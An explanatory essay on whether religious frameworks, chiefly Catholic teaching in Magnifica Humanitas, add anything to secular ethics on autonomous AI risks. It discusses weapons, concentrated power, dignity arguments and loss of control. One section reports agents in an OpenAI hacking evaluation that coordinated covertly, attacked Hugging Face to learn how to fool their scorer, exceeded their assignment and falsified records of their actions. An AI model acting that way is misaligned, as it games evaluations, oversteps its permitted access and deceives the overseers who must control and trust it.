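# Whether religious and theological frameworks offer distinctive resources for responding to the risks of autonomous AI

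## Autonomous AI, its risks, and what theology might add

Autonomous AI carries out a task through many steps without a person approving each one. It may find a flaw in a program, handle a firm's purchases or choose a missile's target. Governments, companies and scholars have argued for years about the dangers of such systems, and religious bodies have joined the argument. The Catholic Church has written the most, above all in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the letter on AI that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026, but Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu writers have taken positions too. Scholars disagree about whether these religious contributions add anything to secular ethics, which is moral reasoning that does not appeal to God or revelation.

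In *Faith meets code*, the Oxford researchers Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green doubt that societies can safely leave theology out of the argument about AI. They point out that most of the world's people are religious and that religious traditions have spent centuries on the question of what it means to be human. These facts do not by themselves show that theology has anything to add, and what counts as adding something depends partly on which danger is under discussion.

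### Weapons, concentrated power and loss of control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signature, and it fires when the readings match a general "target profile", such as one for a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

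A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. Landmines do, and so do some of the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. A drone that only steers itself does not, and neither does software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Excluding that software gives lawyers a boundary they need, but the moral worry may still apply, since an officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds may exercise very little judgement. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and usually away from civilians and under the watch of an operator who can intervene. The ICRC fears that militaries are loosening those limits just as swarms and AI targeting arrive. Most of the religious argument concerns weapons that select human beings as targets.

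Concentrated power would be a danger even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described the extreme case in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi as a small elite gaining de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. This could happen through a coup with AI-run military forces, but Hadshar argues that slower routes deserve attention too. According to the essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, in the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Whether this economic concentration turns into political control depends on governments as much as on the firms.

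Another risk is that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, covers such scenarios. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, they could arise if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Definitions of loss of control vary considerably between documents, and some include fairly minor episodes. The most severe scenarios involve existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

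### The Hugging Face break-in

A documented case from July 2026 falls well short of that far end. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had turned a shared software repository into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

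The apparent motive was a strange one. Many of the agents had received tasks that, through an oversight, had no solution. Within hours the group had found a way to fabricate the right answers, but the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised, in their own reasoning, that it lay outside their assignment, and some developed ways to falsify the records of what they had done. ("Motive" and "expected" describe patterns in the text that the agents produced. Whether anything like a will lies behind the text is a separate question, and one on which theologians have views.)

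Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and for about a week nobody there knew of it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI, as a customer, asked the next day whether the intruders had reached its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July.

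The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, looked almost entirely at one week of activity, and used AI agents, which they call often unreliable, for much of the reading. Some details may therefore change, but the central fact will not, because OpenAI has publicly accepted responsibility. It is harder to say how much that fact proves. The models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. This loss of control lasted days and was much less serious than a system that nobody can stop. Still, the graver scenarios depend on agents coordinating against their developer's intentions without the developer noticing, and hundreds of agents did so here.

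### Some theological terms

Theology is disciplined reasoning about God, and about the world and human life in relation to God. Theologians mostly work from inside a tradition. A Christian theologian treats scripture and earlier church teaching as evidence, which a secular philosopher would not, though the two may well reach the same conclusions.

The image of God is the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own likeness. Jews and Christians have long used it as the basis for equal human worth. This worth, usually called dignity, belongs to every human being regardless of ability, conduct or usefulness. On this account, God confers it, so nobody can earn or forfeit it. Theologians disagree about what the likeness consists in. Some locate it in reason, others in the capacity for relationship or in a task of caring for the world. The disagreement matters for AI because, if the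 likeness lies in reason alone, a machine that reasons well might seem to share it.

Providence is God's care for and governance of the world. Believers in providence hold that history has a direction and that God governs how it ends. In most versions of the doctrine, human choices are also real and people are responsible for them, so belief in providence does not by itself settle whether God would let a catastrophe happen. Among the risks of autonomous AI, the doctrine is most relevant to loss of human control and human extinction.

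Natural law means moral requirements that people can know by reasoning about human nature and its proper ends. On this view, people can learn that murder is wrong without the Bible, by thinking carefully about what human beings are and what allows them to live well. This makes natural law useful to a church that wants to persuade outsiders. But the better it works, the less its conclusions depend on revelation, which is a problem for anyone who claims that theology is distinctive.

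Catholic social teaching, which official texts also call the Social Doctrine of the Church, is the body of papal and church teaching on society that began in 1891 with Pope Leo XIII's letter *Rerum Novarum*. In a June 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Paul Hedges places the letter in a time of rampant capitalism and industrialisation and identifies the working class as its main concern. Later popes applied the same approach to other social questions, arguing largely from dignity and the common good. Because the tradition began by addressing factory owners and their workers, it has an obvious starting point for discussing AI companies.

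### What authority an encyclical has

Much of this teaching comes in encyclicals, letters in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching on a current concern. Popes have written nearly 300 since 1740, according to The Catholic Weekly's *What exactly is an encyclical?*, and the Church does not regard them as divinely inspired or as new revelation. They belong to the pope's everyday teaching authority, or "ordinary magisterium", and rank below his rare "ex cathedra" declarations, which Catholics hold to be free from error.

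An encyclical nonetheless carries more authority for Catholics than a pope's personal opinion. EWTN News' *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* cites *Lumen Gentium*, a Second Vatican Council document that requires "a religious submission of the mind and will" to such teaching. It is less clear how far this requirement extends to policy. Catholic theologians commonly distinguish a document's moral principles from its judgements about particular laws or technologies, and allow more disagreement about the judgements.

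The duty applies only to Catholics. *Magnifica Humanitas* also addresses other Christians and all "men and women of goodwill", but Ascension Press' *A Complete Guide to Pope Leo’s First Encyclical* says only that non-Catholic Christians are invited to receive papal teaching. A Buddhist engineer or an atheist government minister owes the encyclical only a fair reading, and has to judge its arguments on their merits. Hedges, in the RSIS commentary, thinks the encyclical allows for this by appealing to universal human rights as well as the image of God.

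### What would make a religious response distinctive

A distinctive resource is something a religious framework supplies that secular ethics does not. People who argue about religion and AI often talk past each other here, because the "something" can be any of four things:

- A new conclusion. The framework leads to a verdict about what to do that secular ethics does not reach. One good secular argument for the same verdict, from premises that non-believers widely hold, defeats a claim of this kind.
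- A better ground. Religious and secular people agree on the verdict, but the religious reason for it is stronger, perhaps because it still holds in cases where the secular reason gives out. Only philosophical argument can settle this, and part of the argument will be about whether God exists.
- A stronger motive. Believers act where others merely agree. This is a claim about behaviour, so quoting doctrine does nothing to establish it.
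- An institution able to act. A church may have schools, investments and weekly gatherings, and the Catholic Church also has diplomats, who take part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

A distinctive resource can still be bad, since a strong motive to act on a mistaken conclusion does harm. It may also belong to only one religion. Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green warn that religions differ from each other as much as they differ from the secular world, so if Catholic theology succeeds, that doesn't show that religion in general does.

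If a religious response supplies none of the four, what remains is moral consolation: comfort or meaning that doesn't change what people judge right, why it is right, or what they do. Consolation still has value. Fenton and Shannahan (2025), in *AI and Religion*, note that religious leaders and institutions help people grieve after terrorist attacks and after disasters such as the Grenfell Tower fire in London. They also credit those leaders with uniting people. A united community may go on to demand an inquiry, and comfort that leads people to act counts as a motive.

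A ban on machines deciding to kill shows that a religious teaching can be distinctive in one sense but not in another. If a church teaches that God forbids handing such a decision to a machine, its conclusion is not new. The ICRC already argues from the law of war for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons aimed at people, along with any whose effects users cannot adequately understand or predict. That law requires attackers to judge whether a target is lawful in the circumstances at the time. A person's status can change just before a strike, as when a soldier surrenders or is wounded, and a weapon that compares sensor readings with a general profile is poorly suited to detecting the change.

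If engineers built a weapon that recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier does, part of the ICRC's case would weaken. The ICRC would still hold that humans must make these legal judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine, but a general might fairly ask why the law should keep that rule if the machine makes fewer mistakes. The ICRC deliberately leaves the ethical questions to be addressed outside its paper. A theologian could reply that the person targeted bears God's image, and that only another person, who will answer for the act, may decide to end such a life. This reply holds however accurate the weapon becomes. If it is sound, theology provides a better ground for an existing conclusion rather than a new conclusion. That is far from certain, since secular philosophers have their own objections to machine killing that do not depend on accuracy.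 Theology might also help a ban succeed by motivating Catholics who would never read a Red Cross paper to campaign for it because a pope has asked them to.

### Four views

Defenders of a theological basis for ethics argue that equal human dignity makes full sense only if it comes from God, and that the case against machines that kill or dominate people depends on that dignity. Secular critics answer that reason, law and human rights support the same conclusions without God. Harsher critics say religious responses comfort people who already agree but give no guidance to those who must make decisions. Other writers hold that religion adds no new premises to the argument but offers language and motives that secular ethics has trouble matching.

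## The view that human dignity needs a theological ground

If human worth depended on what people can do, every new ability of AI would threaten it. Defenders of a theological ground for dignity think that secular accounts tend to have this weakness. In their view, God gives all human beings equal worth, so a machine that outperforms everyone doesn't reduce anyone's worth. Pope Leo XIV teaches this in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Philosophers had developed a stricter version years earlier, with animals rather than machines in mind.

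### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026. According to the Vatican's notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. He presumably chose the date to present AI as a social question on the scale of industrial labour.

In paragraphs 7–10, Leo illustrates two uses of power with two building projects from the Bible. In Genesis, the people of Babel build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, returns to a ruined Jerusalem and organises its people to rebuild the wall, many of them repairing the stretch in front of their own house. The projects differ in whom the work serves and who has a share in it, not in whether they use technology, since both took engineering and coordination. The images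 show that Leo's main worry is about power, though a regulator couldn't use them to determine which AI companies are misusing it.

The foundation comes in chapter two, where Leo teaches that every person is the image of God and that all persons therefore have equal dignity. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an earlier note on AI from two Vatican departments, is explicit about whom this covers. According to its paragraph 34, dignity remains whole in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who is suffering. (The first of these examples is a reminder that the theological ground brings commitments with it. Many secular defenders of human dignity would not count a fetus.)

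In paragraph 99, Leo describes AI as an imitation of human intelligence, without a body, a conscience or responsibility. The 2025 note also gives more of the reasoning here. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who learns through a body and a history, for example from an illness or a reconciliation. Engineers use the word "intelligence" in a narrower sense, and count a system as intelligent if it produces suitable answers, however it produces them. The departments conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that only a human being is a moral agent, meaning someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences.

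Leo also denies, in paragraph 104, that AI is morally neutral. People who call technology neutral usually mean that a tool is as good or bad as the person using it. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that people already make moral choices when they design these systems and decide what they are for. It adds that the finished products reflect the outlook of their developers, owners, users and regulators, and can reinforce unjust relations of power. For instance, a program that ranks job applicants applies somebody's idea of a good employee, even if the manager using it has the best intentions.

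The passage most relevant to AI companies is paragraph 107, where Leo objects that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend them to have. The objection applies even if alignment works perfectly. If a system used by a billion people reflected exactly what a small group of executives and engineers think is good, better alignment would give that group more influence over everyone else. An alignment researcher could fairly answer that the field studies how to give a system values, and that whose values to use is a political question. But companies can't wait for that question to be settled, so for now they choose the values themselves.

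Rose Hadshar's worry about concentrated power has the same structure and does not depend on theology, but Leo's premises add a reason to object to such concentration. If God gives all people equal dignity, owning the computers does not give anyone the right to decide how other people live, even if they do it kindly.

In paragraph 110, Leo calls for "disarming" AI, in a wide sense close to taking it out of contests for dominance. He deals with weapons separately, in paragraphs 197–200. The call is much less definite than a disarmament treaty, because inspectors can count missiles but it is hard to say what they would check to confirm that a language model had been disarmed.

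### Finitude, grace and transhumanism

Transhumanism is the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Leo answers it in paragraphs 115–128 by appealing to finitude and grace. Finitude is the condition of being limited by illness, dependence on others and death. Grace is God's help, which nobody earns. In Christian teaching, human fulfilment is a gift of grace, so someone who tries to reach it by upgrading body and mind has misunderstood what it is.

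In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Marius Dorobantu, a theologian who works on AI, challenges a more extreme version of the transhumanist hope. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil expect machines to fill the universe with intelligence, and they see humanity's role as bringing those machines into existence. Dorobantu argues that this differs, despite a resemblance, from some Christian theologians' view that humanity should raise up the material world. He says that information is not spirit, and that in the Christian view the purpose of raising up the world is to bring people and God closer together. Without that relationship, he argues, the futurists' process has no purpose and leads to a universe in which eventually nothing more can happen.

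The appeal to finitude alone can't settle which treatments to refuse, because medicine also fights human limits. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican rejoices at the evils that technology has remedied, and it would not oppose a cure for dementia, though that would remove a limit. The appeal is a stronger objection to valuing people by their abilities. If worth rose with ability, enhanced people would be worth more than everyone else, which is incompatible with a dignity that God gives equally.

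### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Both documents derive dignity from the image of God, describe AI as a human product without moral agency, and deny that technology is neutral. Leo's encyclical carries more authority than the earlier note, which two departments issued with a pope's approval, but most of what it adds is about politics.

The Vatican's 2025 note treats control and concentrated power separately. In paragraph 45, it warns that people may lose some control over AI as systems learn more independently, and asks how to direct them to the good of people. In paragraph 53, it objects to the power of a few companies. Leo connects the two subjects in his paragraph on alignment, since whoever solves the control problem will also have to decide what "the good of people" means. He also gives transhumanism fourteen paragraphs, whereas the note briefly mentions superintelligence and greatly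 extended lifespans as things that some researchers hope for and others fear.

In the older document, the departments write that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. OpenAI's agents were arguably still doing so when they later broke into Hugging Face, since they were after a good score, but nobody had assigned them the target or the method. "Ultimately" has to be read broadly for the claim to cover this case. The departments said that existential risk deserves serious attention, but they called misuse by malicious people the more immediate concern.

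### Wolterstorff's argument

A believer may accept on the Church's authority that dignity comes from God. An unbeliever will want to know why it has to come from there. The best-known recent answer belongs to the Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who developed it in his 2008 book *Justice: Rights and Wrongs*. Wolterstorff (2009), in *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, condensed the book's argument into a lecture. Its steps are these:

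1. Someone has a right to a certain treatment when anything less would fail to respect that person's worth.
2. Human rights are rights that people have simply because they are human beings.
3. Worth always depends on something about whoever has it, such as a property, a capacity, an achievement or a relationship.
4. Human rights therefore need a feature that every human being has, that no other animal has, and that gives each human being more worth than any animal.
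5. No capacity is such a feature.
6. Human nature, considered apart from what a particular person can do, is not such a feature either.
7. Secular philosophers have so far proposed nothing else that would do the job.
8. God's redemptive love, which is permanent and equal for all human beings, does not depend on any capacity and gives great worth to those who receive it.
9. So theism can ground the rights of all human beings, and no available secular account can.

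The argument depends mostly on step 5. Philosophers most often propose rational agency, the ability to act for reasons, as the relevant capacity, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant. Some higher mammals seem to have it. A philosopher can exclude them by requiring more, such as the ability to form, follow and revise a life plan. That requirement rules out chimpanzees, but it also rules out people with advanced Alzheimer's disease or in a permanent coma.

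To include these people, the philosopher has to loosen the requirement. Requiring only that someone once had the ability would cover Alzheimer's patients but not infants, so the requirement becomes having the ability, having had it, or being on the way to it. That still excludes people with severe mental impairments from birth. The last move is to require only that a being belong to a species whose properly formed members develop the ability. This includes everyone, but merely belonging to such a species is not very impressive, and a chimpanzee that actually acts for reasons has something better. Wolterstorff compares the process to a seesaw, because raising the requirement excludes some people, while lowering it to include them leaves less basis for their worth.

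Wolterstorff argues for step 6 with an analogy to cars. A BMW that will never run again still has an admirable design, but he would rather have a Ford that works. Similarly, he thinks a human nature that cannot function gives a person less worth than some animals have from functioning well. Readers may find this comparison repellent, which is partly the point. Anyone who is sure that the person matters more than the chimpanzee, but cannot say why in terms of abilities or design, has the intuition he wants to explain.

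He claims to have shown only that if God loves people in this way, their rights have a ground, not that God exists. He grants that secular ethics can ground the rights of people who can plan their lives. He also leaves open the possibility that someone will find a secular ground for the rights of everyone else, since philosophers have had strokes of genius before.

In an earlier lecture with the same title, Wolterstorff also considers the reply, from Richard Rorty and others, that a society which already respects human rights doesn't need a ground for them and can rely on sympathy. Wolterstorff doubts this, because a torturer who thinks his victim deserves no better may enjoy her screams, so feeling without conviction does not protect her. He fears that if belief in God faded, respect for rights would eventually fade too. The argument from worth could be sound even if this prediction about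 societies turned out wrong.

### A machine on the seesaw

Capacity accounts have a harder time with AI agents than with chimpanzees. A philosopher can always exclude animals by requiring a more sophisticated ability. With machines this tends to backfire, because a more demanding intellectual test excludes more people and makes the machine look better by comparison. The agents that attacked Hugging Face formed plans together and changed them as they learned more. A philosopher might insist that dignity requires having a life to plan, which the agents didn't have. But if dignity depends on skill at pursuing and revising complex aims, they showed more of it than a newborn child does.

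Basing dignity on consciousness would exclude machines if they are not conscious, but it would also include many animals and exclude a person who will never wake from a coma. It would therefore not give all human beings the special worth that human rights seem to require.

If human worth comes from God's love, infants and people with dementia have no less of it than anyone else, because that love does not depend on what a person can do. For the same reason, intelligence would not give a machine more worth than a person. But this does not show that a machine could have no such worth. Wolterstorff's defender would need a further reason to think that God does not love machines, and the argument about infants and Alzheimer's patients does not provide one.

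### Whether love can create worth

Step 8 is the weakest part of the argument. A parent's love for a child usually responds to the child's worth. Wolterstorff needs a kind of love that creates worth, and philosophers have challenged him on whether such love exists. *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights*, a review of the book in First Things, reports the philosopher Paul Weithman's comparison with *The Velveteen Rabbit*, the children's story in which a boy's love helps make a toy rabbit real.

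The comparison is close to Wolterstorff's own example, which David Redmond (2017) recounts in *Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights*. A boy called Nathan loves an ugly stuffed animal because he has bonded with it, though he knows that other toys are nicer. Wolterstorff first thought that God's love for people was this sort of attachment, but he later gave the idea up. Someone who destroys Nathan's toy wrongs Nathan but not the toy. Likewise, God's attachment to human beings explains why hurting a person wrongs God, but not why it wrongs the person.

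Oddly, Wolterstorff had presented the first half of this as a strength. In his earlier lecture he quotes John Calvin, the Protestant reformer, who taught that nobody can injure another human being without wounding God. A believer who takes that seriously has a strong motive for restraint, but that motive doesn't explain what makes people worth respecting.

Wolterstorff instead grounds human dignity in God's desire for friendship. He imagines a good king who is lonely and chooses some of his subjects as friends. The choice honours them, and Wolterstorff argues that honouring someone gives that person worth. As evidence, he points out that the chosen subjects can now be wronged in new ways. For example, a neighbour who sneers "Big deal!" at the news insults the person the king has honoured.

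Redmond gives two counterexamples. In the first, the king never chose a man called James, but James and his neighbour both believe that he did. The neighbour's sneer seems to wrong James just as much, so the wrong did not depend on the king's choice. In the second, James has won a car and the neighbour sneers at that. This also insults James, though nobody thinks winning a car raises a man's worth as a human being. In each case the neighbour shows contempt for something good in the life of a person who already had worth. If Wolterstorff is right about the secular accounts and Redmond is right about Wolterstorff, nobody has yet explained what human dignity rests on.

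Redmond notes that the philosopher Jordan Wessling has raised a new form of an older problem, which resembles the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro* about whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy. If God loves human beings because they have worth, that worth needs a ground other than his love. If he loves them for no reason, his choice of people rather than crocodiles looks arbitrary. The friendship version can explain this choice, because human beings are persons by nature and so have the potential to be God's friends. But this explanation reintroduces the disputed idea of human nature. It also strengthens the case for machine dignity, since an artificial person, if there could be one, might be capable of friendship with God as well.

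A theologian could reply that a king is the wrong comparison. Kings notice value or fail to notice it, but if God is the source of all value, then being loved by God may be the same as having worth. This position is coherent, and many Christians hold something like it. But it is of little use in arguing with an unbeliever, because it assumes the relation between God and value that the story of the king was supposed to make plausible.

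Believers also disagree about Wolterstorff's version. *Human rights and divine justice* (2014) accepts that God's special relationship with human beings is the best ground for human rights, but criticizes his accounts of love and worth. In a post on The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and politics, another critic objects that basing everyone's rights on one Christian idea of God raises more questions than it answers.

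### The image of God as a relationship

Leo's account of dignity starts from the image of God, while Wolterstorff's ends with God's love. The difference matters because if the image consists in resembling God in some capacity, such as reason, then people who lack that capacity lack the image. Dignity would again depend on a capacity, even in a theological account. Wolterstorff makes this argument and extends it to any role that depends on a capacity.

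The same objection partly applies to the Vatican's position. Paragraph 15 of *Antiqua et Nova* describes rationality as part of human nature, whether a person exercises it well or poorly. This is the human-nature view that Wolterstorff considers insufficient. The document needs a further ground to protect the people named in paragraph 34, and it provides one elsewhere by saying that God creates human beings and calls them to share his life.

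In *Creating in Our Own Image*, Noreen Herzfeld (2002) sorts interpretations of the image of God into substantive, functional and relational ones. She finds the same three approaches in AI research, where people have tried to reproduce reasoning, perform useful tasks, or build something that can hold a conversation.

Substantive interpretations place the image of God in a human capacity, usually reason, and AI undermines these interpretations most directly. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (2022) lists recognising faces, summarising texts and playing chess among the abilities that people once took as signs of a uniquely human rationality and that programmers have since given to machines. A theologian can always point to some other ability that machines haven't mastered, but theologians have been doing this for decades, and each new choice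 has been harder to defend than the last.

On a functional interpretation, people are God's image because of what God appoints them to do. The Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad compared human beings, as representatives of God's rule on earth, to the statues that ancient kings set up in provinces where they did not appear in person. Dorobantu argues that AI could cause trouble for this interpretation. Human beings have treated animals cruelly and damaged the climate, so a superintelligent machine might well govern creation better than they have, which raises the question of whether it would then be a better image of God.

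Dorobantu replies with an idea from the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, for whom the human task is priestly as well as practical, since humans are meant to raise the world into union with God. A machine that managed fisheries perfectly would not have done that. The reply keeps a place for human beings, but only by giving them a task at which nobody can measure performance. It also fails to account for the dignity of the patient in a coma, who isn't performing that task. Stewardship looks safer as a ground for dignity if it is an appointment that holds even when the person appointed cannot act, but then dignity rests on God's choice rather than on the function humans perform.

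Herzfeld prefers the relational interpretation, which she takes from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. For Barth, the image of God exists in the relationship between people and God, and secondarily in their relationships with one another, rather than in a quality that individuals possess. Herzfeld writes of visiting a 93-year-old friend who can do very little and is still in the image of God. She concludes that if relationship is central to being human, people need not fear that machines will replace them.

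Barth also gives four conditions for a full encounter between two beings. They look each other in the eye, which includes being open to each other. They speak and listen with real understanding. They help each other, and they do so gladly, without compulsion. Herzfeld offers these as tests for a humanlike AI. When she wrote, no program could hold a convincing conversation, and she considered this one of the obstacles. By January 2025 the Vatican was warning that people could no longer assume they would know whether they were talking to a machine. The remaining conditions depend on whether anything in the machine understands, discloses itself or acts freely, and observing its behaviour may never settle that.

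A worse problem is that some human beings fail the tests. A newborn does not help anyone, and a person in a permanent coma does not speak or look anyone in the eye. If bearing God's image meant taking part in encounters of Barth's kind, these people would not bear it. Herzfeld's friend is an easier case because, by Herzfeld's account, the friend is still intelligent. The relational view protects everyone only if the relationship that counts is the one with God and God maintains it when the human being can do nothing, which brings the view very close to Wolterstorff's.

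Dorobantu proposes vulnerability as a different mark of real relationship. People need each other because they can be hurt and will die, and they become close by taking that risk. In Christian belief, God accepted the same risk by becoming human and dying on a cross. A machine with backup copies risks very little, so Dorobantu doubts that it could have relationships of this kind. One large advantage of vulnerability over reason is that infants and dementia patients have at least as much of it as anyone else. But every animal is vulnerable too, and an engineer could build a robot with no backups. Dorobantu also expected AI to be coldly rational, which poorly describes systems that learned from human writing and attacked Hugging Face over a check that apparently did not exist.

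His conclusion does not depend on these predictions. He asks what would follow if science one day explained human beings completely and found that they were deterministic machines. That would obviously not mean that people had lost their dignity. So, he argues, theologians should stop looking for dignity in people's inner qualities and look to their relationship with God and with each other. Herzfeld has continued to hold a similar view. On The UpWords Podcast's *AI, Theology, and What It Means to Be Human* (2026), she still discussed embodiment and relationship, and urged churches to be cautious about AI in ministry.

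### If AI gains what it now lacks

Critics can object that paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas* makes claims about a technology that changes every few months, while an encyclical is supposed to last longer. Leo partly concedes this in paragraph 98, just before he makes the claims. The 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* is inconsistent on this point. Paragraph 32 says AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, but paragraph 61 says without qualification that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy.

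Leo says AI lacks a body, a conscience and responsibility, but these claims are not equally open to refutation. If "body" means a physical machine with sensors, the first claim is out of date, because engineers already put AI into robots. If it means a living body united with a soul, as in Catholic teaching, no advance in robotics could refute the claim, but unbelievers have no reason to accept it. The claim about conscience is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. They may have overruled a conscience, or they may have produced the words without having one. Responsibility is only partly a question of fact, because it depends on whom other people can reasonably hold to account. Dorobantu expects machines to remain unlike people, but he thinks it unwise for theologians to declare that no machine will ever be a self when nobody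 knows what makes a human being one.

Even if Leo is wrong about all three, and some future AI has a body, a conscience and responsibility in whatever sense he intended, most of his argument is unaffected. People would still have equal dignity, because that never depended on being cleverer or more conscientious than something else. The system's values would still have come from somewhere, and if a few people had chosen them, the objection in paragraph 107 would be more serious, because a more capable system has more influence. The case against transhumanism doesn't depend on these three claims either.

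Leo and the 2025 departments both treat AI as something that people make, own and direct, and for which people alone must answer. If a machine had a conscience, this distinction between persons and tools would no longer hold. Owning the machine would start to look like owning a person, and the claim that only human beings can be morally responsible would be false. The theological ground for human dignity would not help defend that claim, because it is meant to protect people whatever their abilities and so cannot exclude a machine for lacking abilities. A church that took its own argument seriously would have to ask whether God loves the machine too, which no test of the machine's abilities could answer.

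## The view that the same conclusions stand without God

The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), agrees with Pope Leo that human beings have a special dignity, and that people who marvel at machines risk forgetting it. But he thinks one can accept this without believing that humans are made in God's image. Wolterstorff had argued that human worth needs God because no secular account of it covers everyone. Harcourt answers that people are special to one another before anyone offers an account of their worth.

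Harcourt wants to avoid a forced choice between Catholic doctrine, which comes with teachings on abortion and homosexuality that many readers reject, and the idea, which he traces to Hobbes and Descartes, that human beings are machines. If they are machines, it is hard to say what place they deserve once a more powerful one exists. Harcourt thinks both options overlook how people already treat each other. They regard dementia as a tragedy rather than a technical failure. They handle a dead body with solemnity, although its intelligence has gone, but treat a robot that has stopped working as rubbish. They give each other names that tie them to ancestors and families. He calls such habits "modes of response", a term he takes, along with much of his argument, from the American philosopher Cora Diamond.

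### Why people do not eat their dead

Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, wrote against Peter Singer and Tom Regan, who defend animals by comparing them with human beings. People who eat meat often point out that animals can't reason or talk. But some human beings with brain damage can't either, and nobody would farm them. Singer and Regan conclude that what matters must be the capacity to suffer and to enjoy life, which animals share. Diamond is a vegetarian herself, but she thinks this argument starts in the wrong place. Her own goes roughly as follows:

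1. People don't eat their dead, even when a car accident or lightning killed them and the meat would be good.
2. Objections to killing or to causing pain can't explain this, because the person is already dead.
3. The distress of other people can't explain it either. They would be distressed because of what it is to eat a dead person, so their distress depends on the very attitude that needs explaining.
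4. The reasons for not eating people therefore include something besides rights, interests and capacities. (Singer's kind of argument gives no reason against eating a cow that lightning has killed.)
5. The same is true of other practices, such as holding a funeral for a two-day-old baby or giving children names.
6. These practices help to form the concept of a human being. They do not follow from some fact about human beings that people discovered beforehand.

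Diamond uses a scene from Dickens's *Hard Times* in which Gradgrind addresses a pupil as "Girl number twenty". Gradgrind would like a world in which a human being is not the kind of thing that needs a name. Depriving the girl of her name differs from cheating her out of an inheritance, which she has an interest in and a right to. Anyone who shares Diamond's reaction to Gradgrind already has a non-theological objection to a weapon that matches a person's heat and shape against a target profile.

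Step 6 is the boldest step. Wolterstorff looked for a feature that gives every human being worth and so explains what people owe to one another. Diamond holds that having duties to human beings is part of the concept of a human being, so those duties don't need a prior ground. If she is right, secular philosophers don't need to find the missing feature, and believers don't need to offer God's love in its place.

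Harcourt concludes that ethical theories and religions, including the teaching on the image of God, are rival attempts to define a specialness that people are already aware of. He also claims that this specialness is "hard-wired", part of the biology of the species. Here he disagrees with Diamond, who insists that her notion of human life is not biological. Biology would help to explain why the responses are so widespread, but relying on it is risky, since it presumably also explains much of people's hostility to strangers.

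### Kant's account of persons

Immanuel Kant offers a justification for the claim that people have dignity. He wrote in 1785 that something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, whereas a person has dignity, which has no equivalent. On a common reading, his reason is that tools and goods have value because somebody has chosen an aim that they serve, and whoever chooses the aim can't have value only because they serve one. Every rational being has to think of itself as having this unconditional value, and so has to grant the same standing to all other rational beings.

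Kant concludes from this that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. People may still use one another as means if they also treat one another as ends. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means, but the driver has agreed to the trip and has her own reasons for making it. A hijacker who forces her to drive treats her merely as a means.

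The rule supports Leo's objection to letting a few people choose the values of AI systems. Suppose a company built its executives' values into a system and used it to steer a billion users without their knowledge or consent. The company would be using those people's minds for its own purposes, and on Kant's account this would be wrong even if the values were good. Kant believed in God, but he thought morality gives people a reason for that belief, rather than the other way round.

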